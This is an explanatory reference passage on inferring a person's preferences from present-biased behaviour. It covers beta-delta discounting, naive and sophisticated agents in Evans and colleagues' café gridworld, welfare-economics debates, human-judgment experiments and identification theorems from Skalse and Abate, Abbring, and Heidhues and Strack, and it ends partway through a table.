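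Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer can predict someone's actions well and still be wrong about their values. For example, someone might spend 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person simply enjoys boring work will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time, while one who understands the goal but gets some details wrong could easily do worse.

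In practice, an observer who assumes the wrong type will probably assume a time-consistent agent. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* lists optimal choice, softmax choice (under the name Boltzmann-rationality) and causal entropy maximisation as the most common models of behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning. None of them includes present bias in its standard form.

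### Is present bias an error or a preference?

Saying that a demonstrator "prefers the café" when x is more than 6 involves a judgment that β should be left out when comparing the rewards. With β included, a demonstrator at Donut North's door would rather have the donut unless x is more than 12. Evans and colleagues make the same judgment when they set out to infer a person's undiscounted preferences.

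Many economists agree with them. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue for judging a person's choices by "long-run utility", which means evaluating them from an earlier standpoint, or equivalently setting β to 1. They accept that economists have not agreed on a criterion. Ericson and Laibson give the usual reason for choosing this one, that long-run preferences are the ones that persist. If x = 10, the demonstrator walking to Donut North would rather end up at the café than with a donut until it reaches the door.

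Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects that nothing in a person's choices shows which of their conflicting rankings is the true one. In his view, deferring to one of them over another is an arbitrary judgment by an outsider. He supports this with several models that lead to exactly the same choices as beta-delta discounting but have different implications for what is good for the person. Three of them are especially relevant here:

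- **Present bias.** The person's true discount factor is δ per period, but an irrational attraction to immediate rewards makes them overweight the present. This is the long-run view.
- **Future bias.** The true discount factor is βδ per period, but irrational anxiety about the future makes the person give distant rewards too much weight.
- **Bargaining.** A patient "planner" and a "doer" who cares only about the present negotiate over every choice, and β is the planner's bargaining power. Bernheim points out that they could just as well be a married couple. Neither of them is making a mistake.

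The future-bias model uses the factor βδ at every step, as did the recursion that wrongly predicted behaviour at the gym. Bernheim argues that the model might still describe what is good for the demonstrator, and no observation of the demonstrator's choices could show otherwise.

The difference can be large. On the café map, the demonstrator reaches Donut South after four moves and the café after seven. If each period of delay should halve a reward, the café has to be worth eight times as much as a donut to justify the longer walk, so x would have to be more than 48, compared with more than 6 on the long-run view. (The example is an addition to Bernheim's argument.) The observer's posterior over x would be the same under either view, because both models produce the same behaviour from the same rewards. But the choice of view affects whether an assistant who wanted to help the demonstrator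 should steer it towards the café or the donut.

One way to avoid choosing between the rankings is to treat each self as a separate person and call an outcome better only if it is better for some self and worse for none. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that this often leads to the same conclusion as the long-run view. At Donut North, however, it cannot rank the café and the donut if x is between 6 and 12, because the self at the start wants the café and the self at the door wants the donut. Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel have proposed another criterion, which never overrules a choice, but Ericson and Laibson note that it too sometimes cannot rank two outcomes.

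However, one of Bernheim and Rangel's own results lends some support to the long-run view. They allow that a person's later selves may care about past consumption, since we can't tell from choices whether they do. They look for plans that no alternative would improve for every self, whatever those feelings are. Bernheim reports that in a standard problem of spreading consumption over time, the only such plan for a beta-delta discounter is the one that is best for the first self. If the "present" is short, this plan is close to the one that is best in the long run.

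Ericson and Laibson prefer "present-focused preferences" to "present bias" as a general label because "bias" implies a mistake. They also suggest that the popularity of paternalistic policies, such as compulsory retirement saving, might be evidence about what is good for people, although they add that policies can be mistaken.

The dispute is about β, not naivety. A naive demonstrator's false forecast can lead to an outcome that is bad even by the present self's ranking. In the five-day task, the day-1 self prefers doing the task immediately to never doing it if b is above 8. If the demonstrator never does the task, the naive model assigns a probability of 0.43 to b being above 8. In that case, the demonstrator ended up with an outcome that the day-1 self ranked below doing the task immediately. The sophisticated model assigns this a probability of 0. Under that model, b is below 8, and on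 each of the five days the demonstrator preferred never doing the task to doing it that day.

*Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (Evans, 2015) distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed ones, the preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts. A naive demonstrator can be wrong about one of those facts, namely what it will do tomorrow. So someone who thinks the present self's ranking should count could still want to correct the naive demonstrator's forecast but leave the sophisticated demonstrator's choice alone.

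## When is bias a better explanation than noise, ignorance or taste?

The observer in the café map and the five-day task knew how strong the demonstrator's bias was, how noisy its choices were and what it believed about the world. An observer of a real person rarely knows any of this. Someone who passes up the nearer donut shop and eats at Donut North may have set out for the café and given in to temptation. But they may also have chosen carelessly, not known that Donut South was open, or preferred the northern branch's donuts.

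### Inferring everything at once

Evans and colleagues let these explanations compete by treating each one as a different possible demonstrator. Five components define a demonstrator in their model: the utility of each restaurant, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its type, its discount rate k and its inverse temperature α. Bayes' rule gives a probability for every combination of the five, called a *joint posterior*:

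P(utilities, beliefs, type, k, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | utilities, beliefs, type, k, α) × P(utilities, beliefs, type, k, α)

The priors are independent and uniform over a limited range. Before seeing any actions, the observer favours no value within the range, and learning k would reveal nothing about the utilities. Seeing the actions makes the components dependent, since a very tempting donut, for example, can explain the same path as a very steep discount curve.

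Evans and colleagues compute the posterior by replacing each continuous range with a grid of values. Their WebPPL program applies Bayes' rule to every combination of these values, which gives an exact posterior for the grid, though the grid only approximates the continuous ranges. The program then finds the probability that the demonstrator prefers the café by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations with that preference.

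An example in StampyAI's copy of the textbook combines eight possible rewards for finishing a task, five discount rates and five noise levels, which makes 200 possible demonstrators.

### One walk, several explanations

In their first example, Evans and colleagues assume that the demonstrator knows which restaurants are open and that the two donut stores are identical. In their model, the walk to Donut North implies that the demonstrator is either naive or very noisy. On a plot of the two utilities, the combinations that fit a naive demonstrator form a band just above the line of equal utility.

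A mistake that loses less utility takes less noise to explain. A consistent demonstrator who prefers donuts makes only one extra move by going to Donut North instead of Donut South. Suppose each move lowers utility by 0.1, as in the textbook's version without discounting, and the demonstrator picks between the two stores in a single softmax choice. It then goes to the farther store 27% of the time if α = 10, but less than 1% of the time if α = 50. (This calculation is not part of the published example.) An observer who thinks people hardly mind walking therefore has less reason to suspect temptation.

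The second example uses the sophisticated demonstrator's detour, but now the demonstrator may not know that the Noodle Shop is closed. Since the detour passes the shop, the demonstrator could have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and carried on to the café.

The observer's conclusion about noodles therefore depends on the demonstrator's beliefs. If the demonstrator was confident that the shop was open, the path is most likely when the demonstrator likes noodles a lot. If it thought the shop was closed, the observer learns nothing from the path about how much the demonstrator likes noodles.

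The k inferred from the same walk depends on the café's utility. If the utility is low, no discount rate explains the detour well, and a higher utility requires steeper discounting. In the beta-delta version of the map, for instance, the upper limit on x was 12 for β = 0.5 and 24 for β = 0.25. Skalse and Abate prove that, for non-exponential discounters in general, more data does not always remove this kind of ambiguity.

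### Why temptation scores low on a single walk

When Evans and colleagues compare explanations for a single walk, false beliefs and tastes score higher than time inconsistency. They explain that even a demonstrator known to be naive or sophisticated would be fairly unlikely to take these paths, because only a narrow range of utilities would produce them.

The observer must average the likelihood over all the utilities that seemed possible beforehand. Only a middle range of café values leads a naive demonstrator to Donut North, so the other values lower the average.

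The following beta-delta calculation, original to this reference, shows the size of the penalty. Each restaurant's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10. As before, β = 0.5, δ = 1, the detour lowers the café's value by 2 and there is no noise. Any meal is better than none. Explanations without temptation assume a consistent demonstrator, and the two donut stores are identical except under the taste explanation.

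| Path | Explanation | What the rewards must satisfy | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Donut North | Naive | Café better than a donut, but less than twice as good | 0.25 |
| To Donut North | Thinks Donut South is closed | Donut better than the café | 0.50 |
| To Donut North | Likes Donut North better than Donut South | Donut North better than the café | 0.67 |
| Detour to the café | Sophisticated | Café better than a donut by more than 2, but less than twice as good | 0.09 |
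| Detour to the café | Thinks the Noodle Shop is open | Noodles better than both | 0.33 |

The observer must also multiply each likelihood by how common the explanation is to get a posterior. Naivety is more probable than ignorance of Donut South only if naive demonstrators are more than twice as common as people who think the store is closed. For the detour, sophisticated demonstrators have to be about 3.7 times as common as people who are mistaken about the Noodle Shop.

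The published scores leave out this second step. They are the average likelihoods of the actions given each explanation, rescaled to add up to 1, so they are not posterior probabilities. Including the second step could change the ranking. Evans and colleagues count a demonstrator as ignorant of Donut South if it gives the store less than a 0.15 chance of being open. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on that belief, only 15% of demonstrators qualify. If the three types are equally common, a third are naive. In the example above, naivety would then score 0.25 × 0.33, or 0.083, slightly above ignorance at 0.50 × 0.15, or 0.075.

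Background knowledge can change the result even more. Suppose the observer knows that the demonstrator prefers the café to either donut store. The average likelihood under naivety doubles to 0.50, because half of the remaining rewards lead to Donut North. The likelihoods under ignorance and taste fall to zero if there is no noise, because both explanations require the demonstrator to prefer a donut store.

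A similar argument applies to Fred, the textbook's example of a smoker who wants to quit. He knows the health risks and has learned from several attempts what the cravings are like, so it is hard to blame his smoking on a false belief. According to the textbook, he also can't rationally come to believe, even briefly, that smoking is worthwhile each time he lights up, because that would require new evidence, and a craving changes what he wants without giving him any.

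### Donuts twice, café once

In the third example, the demonstrator eats at the donut chain in two of the three episodes and takes the sophisticated demonstrator's detour to the café in the other. Evans and colleagues' model still assigns a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) to the demonstrator preferring the café.

A model without time inconsistency infers that the demonstrator prefers donuts and has to treat the trip to the café as noise, which also makes its predictions about future choices vague. The 0.59 figure rises as the observer gives less prior probability to very noisy demonstrators.

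An invented beta-delta example shows how this works. A donut is worth 6, and the café is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 12, so the observer starts with even odds on which one the demonstrator prefers. The demonstrator eats lunch three times:

- With the detour closed, it goes to Donut South.
- With the detour open, it takes the detour to the café.
- Starting right next to a donut store, it eats a donut.

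A sophisticated demonstrator with β = 0.5 and no noise does all three if x is between 8 and 12. A consistent demonstrator without noise never does all three, because it chooses the same food every time and never takes the detour. Suppose the only alternative to the sophisticated demonstrator is a consistent one that chooses among whole routes with α = 0.5.

| Prior probability of the noisy consistent demonstrator | Posterior probability that the demonstrator prefers the café |
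|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 |

An observer who considers only noise infers that the demonstrator prefers the donuts, but one who gives even a 10% chance to sophistication infers a preference for the café, because the noisy demonstrator would produce these three lunches only about 1% of the time. The published result is much less decisive, probably in part because the observer there is also unsure of the type, k and the other utilities. The temptation explanation then fits only a small part of the grid.

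The two explanations also predict different behaviour if the demonstrator faces the second lunch again. The sophisticated model predicts the detour with certainty, while the noisy model gives it a probability of at most about 25%, whatever the café is worth. Each further detour would therefore multiply the odds in favour of sophistication by at least four.

### What noise cannot explain

Softmax noise doesn't push mistakes in a particular direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) illustrates this with a graduate student who loses sleep trying to meet a paper deadline and then misses it. The student probably underestimated how long the paper would take. But an observer who assumes only noise can't rule out the opposite, that the student overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. To correct for the student's error, the observer needs to know that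 people tend to underestimate how long tasks take.

Procrastination also tends to go in one direction. The textbook has a ten-day example much like the one from Steinhardt and Evans. With two days left and no work done, an observer who assumes consistent planning gives last-minute work a probability of only 0.005, while one who allows for naive hyperbolic discounting gives it about 0.2. The second probability is no higher because the demonstrator might still be consistent and uninterested, or too impatient to work even at the last minute.

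Noise is an especially unconvincing explanation when the demonstrator accepts a penalty to prepare for something it never does. In slides about their paper, Evans and colleagues describe someone who can promise a friend comments on a draft. After promising, the person incurs a tiny penalty each day until the comments are written, which takes a day of tedious work. The demonstrator promises immediately and then does nothing for the remaining seven days.

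Without noise, a consistent demonstrator would promise only if it was going to do the work. An observer who assumes consistency must therefore infer a lot of noise and little interest in helping the friend. An observer who allows for naivety can instead infer a high k, since a naive demonstrator makes the promise and then keeps putting off the work. This observer also infers a low value for helping, but not as low as the first observer's estimate.

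### What people infer from the same walks

Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the walks. In a pilot study, participants wrote their own explanations, and four of the most common became the options in Experiment 1. In that experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either the naive or the sophisticated path, then rated the explanations from 1 to 3. They knew that the demonstrator had accurate information, and they had already seen it go to the café twice.

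For the naive path, the possible explanations were that the demonstrator was tempted by the donut, wanted variety or preferred donuts, or that the café was too far away. For the sophisticated path, they were that the demonstrator was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked the longer walk or wanted to try the noodles. The temptation explanation got the highest average rating in both groups.

This setup favours temptation as an explanation. Telling participants that the demonstrator was well informed rules out ignorance, and the two earlier café visits make a general preference for donuts unlikely. If the model is correct, people were right to favour temptation under those conditions. However, the options didn't include a simple mistake, so the ratings can't show that people preferred temptation to noise.

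Participants in Experiment 2 did not get this help. They saw one path, with no earlier visits and no assurance that the demonstrator was well informed. The donut stores could differ in quality, and the Noodle Shop was closed in the sophisticated version. This time participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive path and 40 for the sophisticated one. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". One participant suggested that the demonstrator hadn't known about the closer donut store.

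Evans and colleagues report that the model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations for both paths. But there were only three named categories, so this agreement shows little more than that "other" came last. The samples are also small. If 40% of 31 people give an explanation, the 95% interval is about ±17 percentage points, which makes it hard to compare participants' ranking of the three named categories with the model's.

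The experiment does support the more modest claim that most people's explanations fit into categories the model can represent. Participants also offered several different explanations for the same path, and an observer who returned a single confident answer would miss that ambiguity.

### Does the 54% match the 59%?

In Experiment 3, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut meals and one café meal, then judged which restaurant the demonstrator preferred. The café was chosen by 54%, and the model's posterior probability for that preference was 0.59. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that agrees with the model.

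Of the 50 people, 27 chose the café and 23 did not. If everyone had guessed by tossing a coin, the chance of at least 27 choosing the café would have been about one in three. The reported 95% interval is ±7 percentage points, or 47% to 61%, which includes 50%.

That interval also looks too narrow. For a simple proportion, the standard error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) = 0.07

so 7 points is one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about ±14 points, or 40% to 68%. Evans and colleagues do not explain how they calculated theirs. Nor do they explain the ±0.05 around the model's 0.59, though exact enumeration has no sampling error. It would take about 600 participants to get a 95% interval of ±4 points, narrow enough to distinguish 54% from an even split.

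Even a precise 54% would be hard to compare with 0.59, because the first is the share of people who gave a particular answer and the second is one observer's degree of belief. If all 50 participants had believed with probability 0.59 that the demonstrator preferred the café, and each had named the likelier restaurant, all of them would have said the café. The numbers should match only if people give each answer with the probability they assign to it, or if beliefs happen to vary between people in a way that produces the same share.

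The result counts against the idea that everyone infers preferences by counting choices, because anyone who did so would have inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and suggest that participants inferred a preference for the café because they recognized the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation. The evidence for this link comes from combining the experiments, since the participants who explained the detour were in Experiments 1 and 2, not Experiment 3. Someone in Experiment 3 could have chosen the café for another reason, such as thinking that anyone who walks that far for a meal must want it.

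### Why use human judges at all?

Evans and colleagues justify comparing their model with human judgments by assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, such as choosing where to eat. People who have changed their route to avoid a tempting food shop have relevant experience. Baker and colleagues had also compared their model with human judgments, but they wanted to explain how people interpret actions, so those judgments were what the model had to match.

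Agreement with human judges is weaker evidence that a model correctly infers what a person values, because the model and the judges could make the same mistake. People might be too quick to see temptation when someone eats a donut, and a model with a temptation parameter would agree with them. The experiments can't reveal such an error because the demonstrator is only a path drawn on a map, with no real preferences to check the answers against.

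Evans and colleagues recognize the problem. At the end of their paper, they prioritize further work on more realistic settings and on alternatives to human judgment as the standard for evaluating algorithms.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) uses one such alternative for a different limitation, how much a person can plan. It infers each person's planning budget from their behaviour in navigation, communication and chess. The model predicts actions as well as or better than softmax models, and the inferred budgets correlate with separate measures such as players' skill. A similar test for present bias would compare the inferred type and β with evidence not used in the inference, such as the demonstrator's forecast of its own behaviour or its willingness to pay for a commitment.

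## Can rewards, present bias and self-awareness be identified separately?

An observer who watches three lunches can only estimate the probability that the demonstrator makes each choice. With unlimited lunches, the observer would know these probabilities exactly but might still not know what produced them. Economists say that data *identify* a quantity if only one value of it fits the probabilities. Two rewards that fit equally well have the same likelihood, so the posterior odds between them stay at the prior odds however long the observer watches.

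The examples below use β = 0.5, δ = 1 and a known α. Those without a named source are original to this reference.

### What unlimited lunches leave open

In the corridor with the turnstile, where the donuts are worth 4 and the café meal 6, the demonstrator goes west to the donuts 73% of the time at α = 1. The observer learns from this percentage only that the donuts are worth 1 more than half the café meal. A demonstrator who valued the donuts at 1 and the café meal at 0 would also go west 73% of the time.

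If we judge the options with β set to 1, the café is better for a demonstrator with the first pair of rewards, and the donuts are better for one with the second. Adding any amount to the donuts' reward and twice that amount to the café's leaves the behaviour unchanged, so an observer can't learn which food the demonstrator prefers in the long run, however many lunches they watch. The earlier calculations avoided this problem by assuming that the observer already knew the donuts' reward.

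If the demonstrator is known to be consistent and δ is 1, the observer can't learn the two values either, but can learn their difference, and its sign shows which food is better.

### Potential shaping for each type

Skalse and Abate describe this kind of ambiguity exactly. Let Φ be a *potential function*, which assigns a number to every state. Two rewards differ by *potential shaping* if their Q-values satisfy

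Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between actions in the same state, so subtracting Φ(s) from all of them changes nothing. No other change to the Q-values leaves the probabilities the same.

With exponential discounting, the new reward is the old one minus Φ(s) plus δΦ(s′), where s′ is the next state and Φ is zero at the end. The best plan stays the same. This formula doesn't carry over to other discount functions, so Skalse and Abate define *naive potential shaping* by applying the equation to the naive demonstrator's Q-values, and *sophisticated potential shaping* by applying it to the sophisticated demonstrator's.

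They prove that two rewards produce the same softmax sophisticated policy exactly when they differ only by sophisticated potential shaping (Theorem 6). The same is true of softmax naive policies and naive potential shaping (Theorem 7). Both results are for episodic problems and assume that the observer knows the type, the discount function and α.

Theorem 5 guarantees that a suitable new reward exists for every Φ. The proof works backwards from the end, and in beta-delta form each step is

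R₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) − βδ·E[W₂(s′)]

The two types calculate the long-run value W₂ differently, so the same Φ can lead to a different new reward for each.

In the gym example, suppose Φ is 30 in the state where the demonstrator enjoys the benefit of exercise and 0 everywhere else. The benefit then falls from 30 to 0, and no choice in that state would reveal the change. Q(exercise) at the gym must stay at −1, so the reward for exercising becomes −1.

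The types differ at the first choice. The naive demonstrator's expected long-run value at the gym falls from 14 to 0, so its reward for buying must rise by 7, from −1 to 6, to compensate. The sophisticated demonstrator always expected to go home from the gym, for a value of 0, so its reward for buying stays at −1.

| | Original reward | Same choices if naive | Same choices if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
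| Buying a membership | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Best plan with β = 1 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home | Go home at once |

An observer can't tell whether the naive demonstrator would benefit greatly from exercise or merely enjoys buying memberships. Knowing that the membership is worth −1 and going home is worth 0 resolves this ambiguity. The observer can then infer from the purchase that the demonstrator expects a long-run value of 14 from exercising, and from its reluctance at the gym how that value divides between effort and benefit. This knowledge doesn't help with the sophisticated demonstrator. It never acts on the long-run value of exercise, so benefits of 30 and 0 remain equally consistent with its choices.

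### Planning with a different discount function

The inferred reward is often meant for a new use, such as working out what would be best for the demonstrator if β were 1. Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about using a reward learned under one discount function to plan under another.

Theorem 9 applies to almost any episodic environment, since it requires only that the demonstrator's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one non-terminal state. It compares the demonstrator's discount function with a new one. If the two differ in the weight they give a reward one period away relative to an immediate reward, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same softmax behaviour under the demonstrator's discount function but different behaviour under the new one. If the new discount function is exponential, at least one such alternative makes a different plan best under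 that function.

Beta-delta discounting weights the next period's reward by βδ relative to the current one, while the exponential discounter used in the long-run view weights it by δ. These weights differ whenever β is below 1, so even perfect knowledge of a present-biased demonstrator's softmax policy doesn't determine its best long-run plan.

The proof adds an amount x to the reward for entering a suitably chosen state and subtracts x/(βδ) from every reward for leaving it. In the gym example, with x = 15, the reward becomes 14 for buying a membership, −46 for exercising and −30 for going home from the gym. The naive and sophisticated demonstrators' choice probabilities stay the same, but a consistent demonstrator's behavior changes. It would have bought a membership and exercised for a total reward of 13, but that total is now −2, so it goes home at once.

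Theorem 9 does not apply if the two ratios are equal. For example, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 give the same first-period ratio as exponential discounting with a factor of 0.45, the factor for judging this demonstrator's welfare under Bernheim's future-bias view. The weights on a reward two periods away still differ, at 0.405 and about 0.20. Theorem 8 covers such cases if the discount functions differ at some delay shorter than the number of states, but it guarantees only that the ambiguity matters in some environment with that many states, not in nearly all of them.

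Both theorems allow the two planners to be of different types but require them to have different discount functions, so neither covers a naive and a sophisticated demonstrator with the same β and δ. The gym example shows that the ambiguity can matter in that case too, although it doesn't establish a general result. A naive demonstrator would prefer to go home at once under the reward in the table's last column, but would prefer to buy under the original reward. An observer of the sophisticated demonstrator therefore couldn't predict what a naive one with the same reward would do.

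### When every type fits

So far the observer has known the type and β. If the rewards are completely unrestricted, even unlimited data from one environment can't identify these either, because for any type, β and δ, the observer can find rewards that reproduce the observed probabilities by working backwards from the last choice.

In the gym table, the rewards in the last column produce the sophisticated demonstrator's choices for every type and every β, because they leave no future value for β to discount. These choices could therefore come from a sophisticated demonstrator who would benefit from exercise or a consistent one who dislikes it.

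Abbring and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sophisticated people. They set the utility of one reference action to zero in every state and show that, for every β and δ, exactly one set of utilities fits the choice probabilities. They therefore need further assumptions to learn β and δ.

They use *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that something affects a person's future prospects but not the immediate utility of a particular action. If the person takes the action more often when it leads to better prospects, the size of the increase shows how much they care about the future. Gridworld models include similar assumptions, such as that rewards depend on the restaurant and not on the individual square, or that two donut stores are identical.

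Abbring and colleagues explain the method with three periods. In period 2, they compare two states in which an action has the same immediate utility but leads to different prospects in period 3. The difference in choices between these states identifies βδ, because the period-2 self discounts period 3 by that factor. Two periods of data cannot identify more than this product.

To separate β from δ, they make a similar comparison in period 1. The period-1 self has to predict the choice of the period-2 self, who discounts period 3 relative to period 2 by βδ rather than by the δ that the period-1 self would prefer. This disagreement gives a second equation, in which δ appears on its own as well as in the product βδ.

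With longer horizons, the equations are polynomials and can have several solutions. Two suitable exclusion restrictions leave finitely many pairs of β and δ, except in special cases where the equations share a common factor. In a problem with J states and no last period, at most J² pairs remain.

### Why the product is easier to measure

Although these restrictions usually identify β and δ formally, Abbring and colleagues find that only the product βδ can be estimated precisely. The two parameters are largely interchangeable in the equations, so a lower β with a higher δ fits the data almost as well.

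A simplified calculation shows how measurement errors grow when an observer estimates β and δ separately. If β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the true weights on rewards one and two periods away are 0.63 and 0.567. The observer measures each weight with an independent standard error of 0.02, then estimates δ by dividing the second weight by the first, and β by dividing the square of the first by the second.

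| Quantity | True value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| βδ | 0.63 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| δ | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| β | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The interval for β is two and a half times as wide as the interval for the product, even though this observer measures the discount weights directly.

Abbring and colleagues also apply their method to purchases of margarine. They assume that a rival brand's price today doesn't affect the utility of buying a given brand but does help predict future prices. Buying a brand also changes which one the household is loyal to next time. Their model has 120 states and 3,400 pairs of states that could provide information about discounting. They say the imprecision appears here too, but the version released in July 2025, a draft from May 2020, omits the estimates because they came from proprietary data.

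They attribute the poor precision to how indirectly an exclusion restriction captures preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias. It captures them only through a person's response to a whole sequence of expected choices.

### Identifying partial naivety

The method assumes the person is sophisticated, because it uses their actual choice probabilities as their predictions of their own future choices. Abbring and colleagues say that it doesn't readily extend to naive or partially naive people.

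Fang and Wang (2015) modeled mammography decisions and allowed for partial naivety, which makes the expected future β a third unknown alongside β and δ. They claimed that exclusion restrictions identify all three. Abbring and Daljord challenged this claim in a comment accepted by the *International Economic Review*, which had published the model. According to a summary by Abbring and colleagues, the comment shows that the main identification claim has no implications for the model and that its main proof is incorrect and incomplete.

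Abbring and colleagues think that Fang and Wang's model may still be formally identified, even though the proof of identification failed. They also cite Mahajan and colleagues' 2019 study of insecticide-treated nets, which shows that partially naive preferences can be identified in a three-period model under particular exclusion restrictions. The positive result for partial naivety therefore covers a much narrower setting than the one Fang and Wang claimed.

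### Completion dates when effort is hidden

In the five-day task, the observer knew that the effort was 4 every day and could learn a lot from the completion date. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) ask what an observer can learn from completion dates without knowing how much effort the task required.

In their model, a person can do a task once before a deadline and may face a penalty for missing it. Each day's payoff from doing the task, which may be negative, is an independent draw from the same distribution. The person knows this distribution and sees each day's draw before deciding whether to act that day, while the observer sees only the exact probability of completion on each day.

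Even a consistent person might wait in this model, hoping for an easier day. As the deadline approaches, fewer chances remain, so waiting becomes less valuable. Heidhues and Strack prove that, for every type, the probability of doing a still-undone task never falls from one day to the next, so a last-minute rush is not evidence of present bias.

In their main results, Heidhues and Strack prove that for any such pattern of non-decreasing probabilities, any β, almost any δ and any penalty, some payoff distribution makes a sophisticated person produce exactly that pattern, and another makes a fully naive person produce it. For the naive case, the slides that accompany the paper state the theorem for δ strictly below 1. Completion dates alone therefore give no information about β, δ or whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. The theorems do not cover partially naive people.

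A wider spread of effort can compensate for present bias because it makes the easy days easier relative to the average. Suppose a compulsory task must be done today or tomorrow, and the observer sees half of all people do it today. Consistent people behave this way if the effort each day is equally likely to be 1 or 2, because 1 is less than the 1.5 they expect tomorrow. People with β = 0.5 would never do the task today under that distribution, because even 1 is more than half of 1.5. But if the effort is equally likely to be 1 or 4, they compare today's effort with half of 2.5, so they do the task today when the effort is 1, which is half the time.

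Heidhues and Strack give a more realistic example with a parking fine due within 30 days. One person is time-consistent, and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.8 and has costs that are typically lower but vary more. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. Both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't yet paid.

Observers often get around this problem by assuming a shape for the distribution. To show how much the assumption matters, Heidhues and Strack simulate a time-consistent person with δ = 1 who has five periods to finish a task. The payoffs follow a uniform distribution. The observer knows δ and the distribution's mean and standard deviation, but may assume the wrong shape.

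| Assumed shape | Estimated β if naive | Estimated β if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

An observer who assumes an extreme-value distribution would conclude that a person with no present bias has a severe one. Softmax probabilities can come from adding an extreme-value random term to the utility of each option, as in the model of Abbring and colleagues. In this example only the task's payoff is random, so the error wouldn't carry over exactly to a softmax model, but it is a reason to distrust an inferred β that depends on the assumed form of the noise.

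Detecting the mistake would take a lot of data. Based on the likelihoods that Heidhues and Strack report, it would take about 660 people's completion dates to favour the correct shape over the extreme-value one by 20 to 1, and at least 100,000 to favour it over the normal one by as much.

Richer data can help. Heidhues and Strack consider an observer who also learns, in every period, how much a sophisticated person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. Near the deadline, this amount falls quickly if the person is waiting for an easier day and more slowly if impatience explains the delay. In their example, 5 periods of such data give no meaningful estimate of β, but 20 periods give a tight one, provided the observer already knows δ.

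### Present bias or a smaller reward

Observing the required effort doesn't always solve the identification problem. *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2021) studies a task with no deadline and a delayed reward. The required effort drifts randomly in continuous time, and the person can act at any moment. The person discounts according to a continuous-time version of beta-delta, and the results relevant here are for the limiting case in which the "present" lasts only an instant.

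A consistent person waits until the effort falls to a fixed fraction of the reward's value, discounted for the delay in payment. The fraction depends on the discount rate and on how much the effort varies. With a discount rate of 5% a year and a volatility of 30%, for example, the fraction is 0.4, so a person offered a reward with a discounted value of 100 acts once the effort falls to 40.

Hyndman and Bisin prove that a sophisticated person behaves exactly like a consistent one whose reward is β times as large. A sophisticated person with β = 0.5 and a reward of 100 acts once the effort falls to 20, and so does a consistent person with a reward of 50. An observer could watch both people do thousands of such tasks, seeing the effort at every moment, and never tell them apart. The data identify β times the reward, but not β or the reward separately.

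An observer who wrongly assumes consistency therefore estimates the reward at β times its true value. If all the tasks have delayed rewards, the observer still ranks them correctly, because every estimate shrinks in the same proportion. The mistake matters when the observer compares a task with an immediate pleasure, or decides whether the task is worth a given effort. When the effort is 30, the observer would advise the sophisticated person to keep waiting, although by the long-run standard they should do the task now.

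A naive person never does the task unless the effort falls to zero. Whenever a consistent person would act, the naive one plans to act an instant later, because the delay makes the effort seem smaller now and leaves the reward almost the same. At the next instant they wait again for the same reason. An observer cannot infer the size of the reward from this behaviour, and one who assumes consistency will conclude that the reward is close to zero.

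With a deadline, present bias is no longer equivalent to a smaller reward. In Hyndman and Bisin's model, a consistent person accepts more effort as the deadline approaches. In their simulations of the limiting case, the sophisticated person accepts less and less, then may do the task at the deadline. This spike in completions can distinguish the two, but only because the model specifies how the effort changes. Heidhues and Strack's theorems show that a spike isn't enough when the payoff distribution could have any shape and the observer knows only the completion dates.

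### Changing the environment

The ambiguities above come mostly from watching one fixed environment. Changing the environment by a known amount can remove them if the rewards stay the same. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied how combining environments narrows the possible rewards, but only under exponential discounting.

The café map shows how this could work for a present-biased demonstrator. Suppose there is no noise, a donut is really worth 6, the café meal is really worth 10, and the detour lowers the meal's value by 2. The observer knows δ and the size of this reduction, but not β or the other rewards. The naive demonstrator ends up at Donut North and the sophisticated one takes the detour, so the observer can tell their types from their routes. The observer then changes one reward at a time and notes when the behaviour changes.

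| Change | Naive switches at | Sophisticated switches at | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the donuts until the demonstrator goes straight to Donut South | +4 | +2 | Café = donut + 4 |
| Improve the café until the demonstrator walks past Donut North | +2 | +2 | β × (café + 2) = donut |
| Worsen the donuts until the demonstrator walks past Donut North | −1 | −1 | β × café = donut − 1 |

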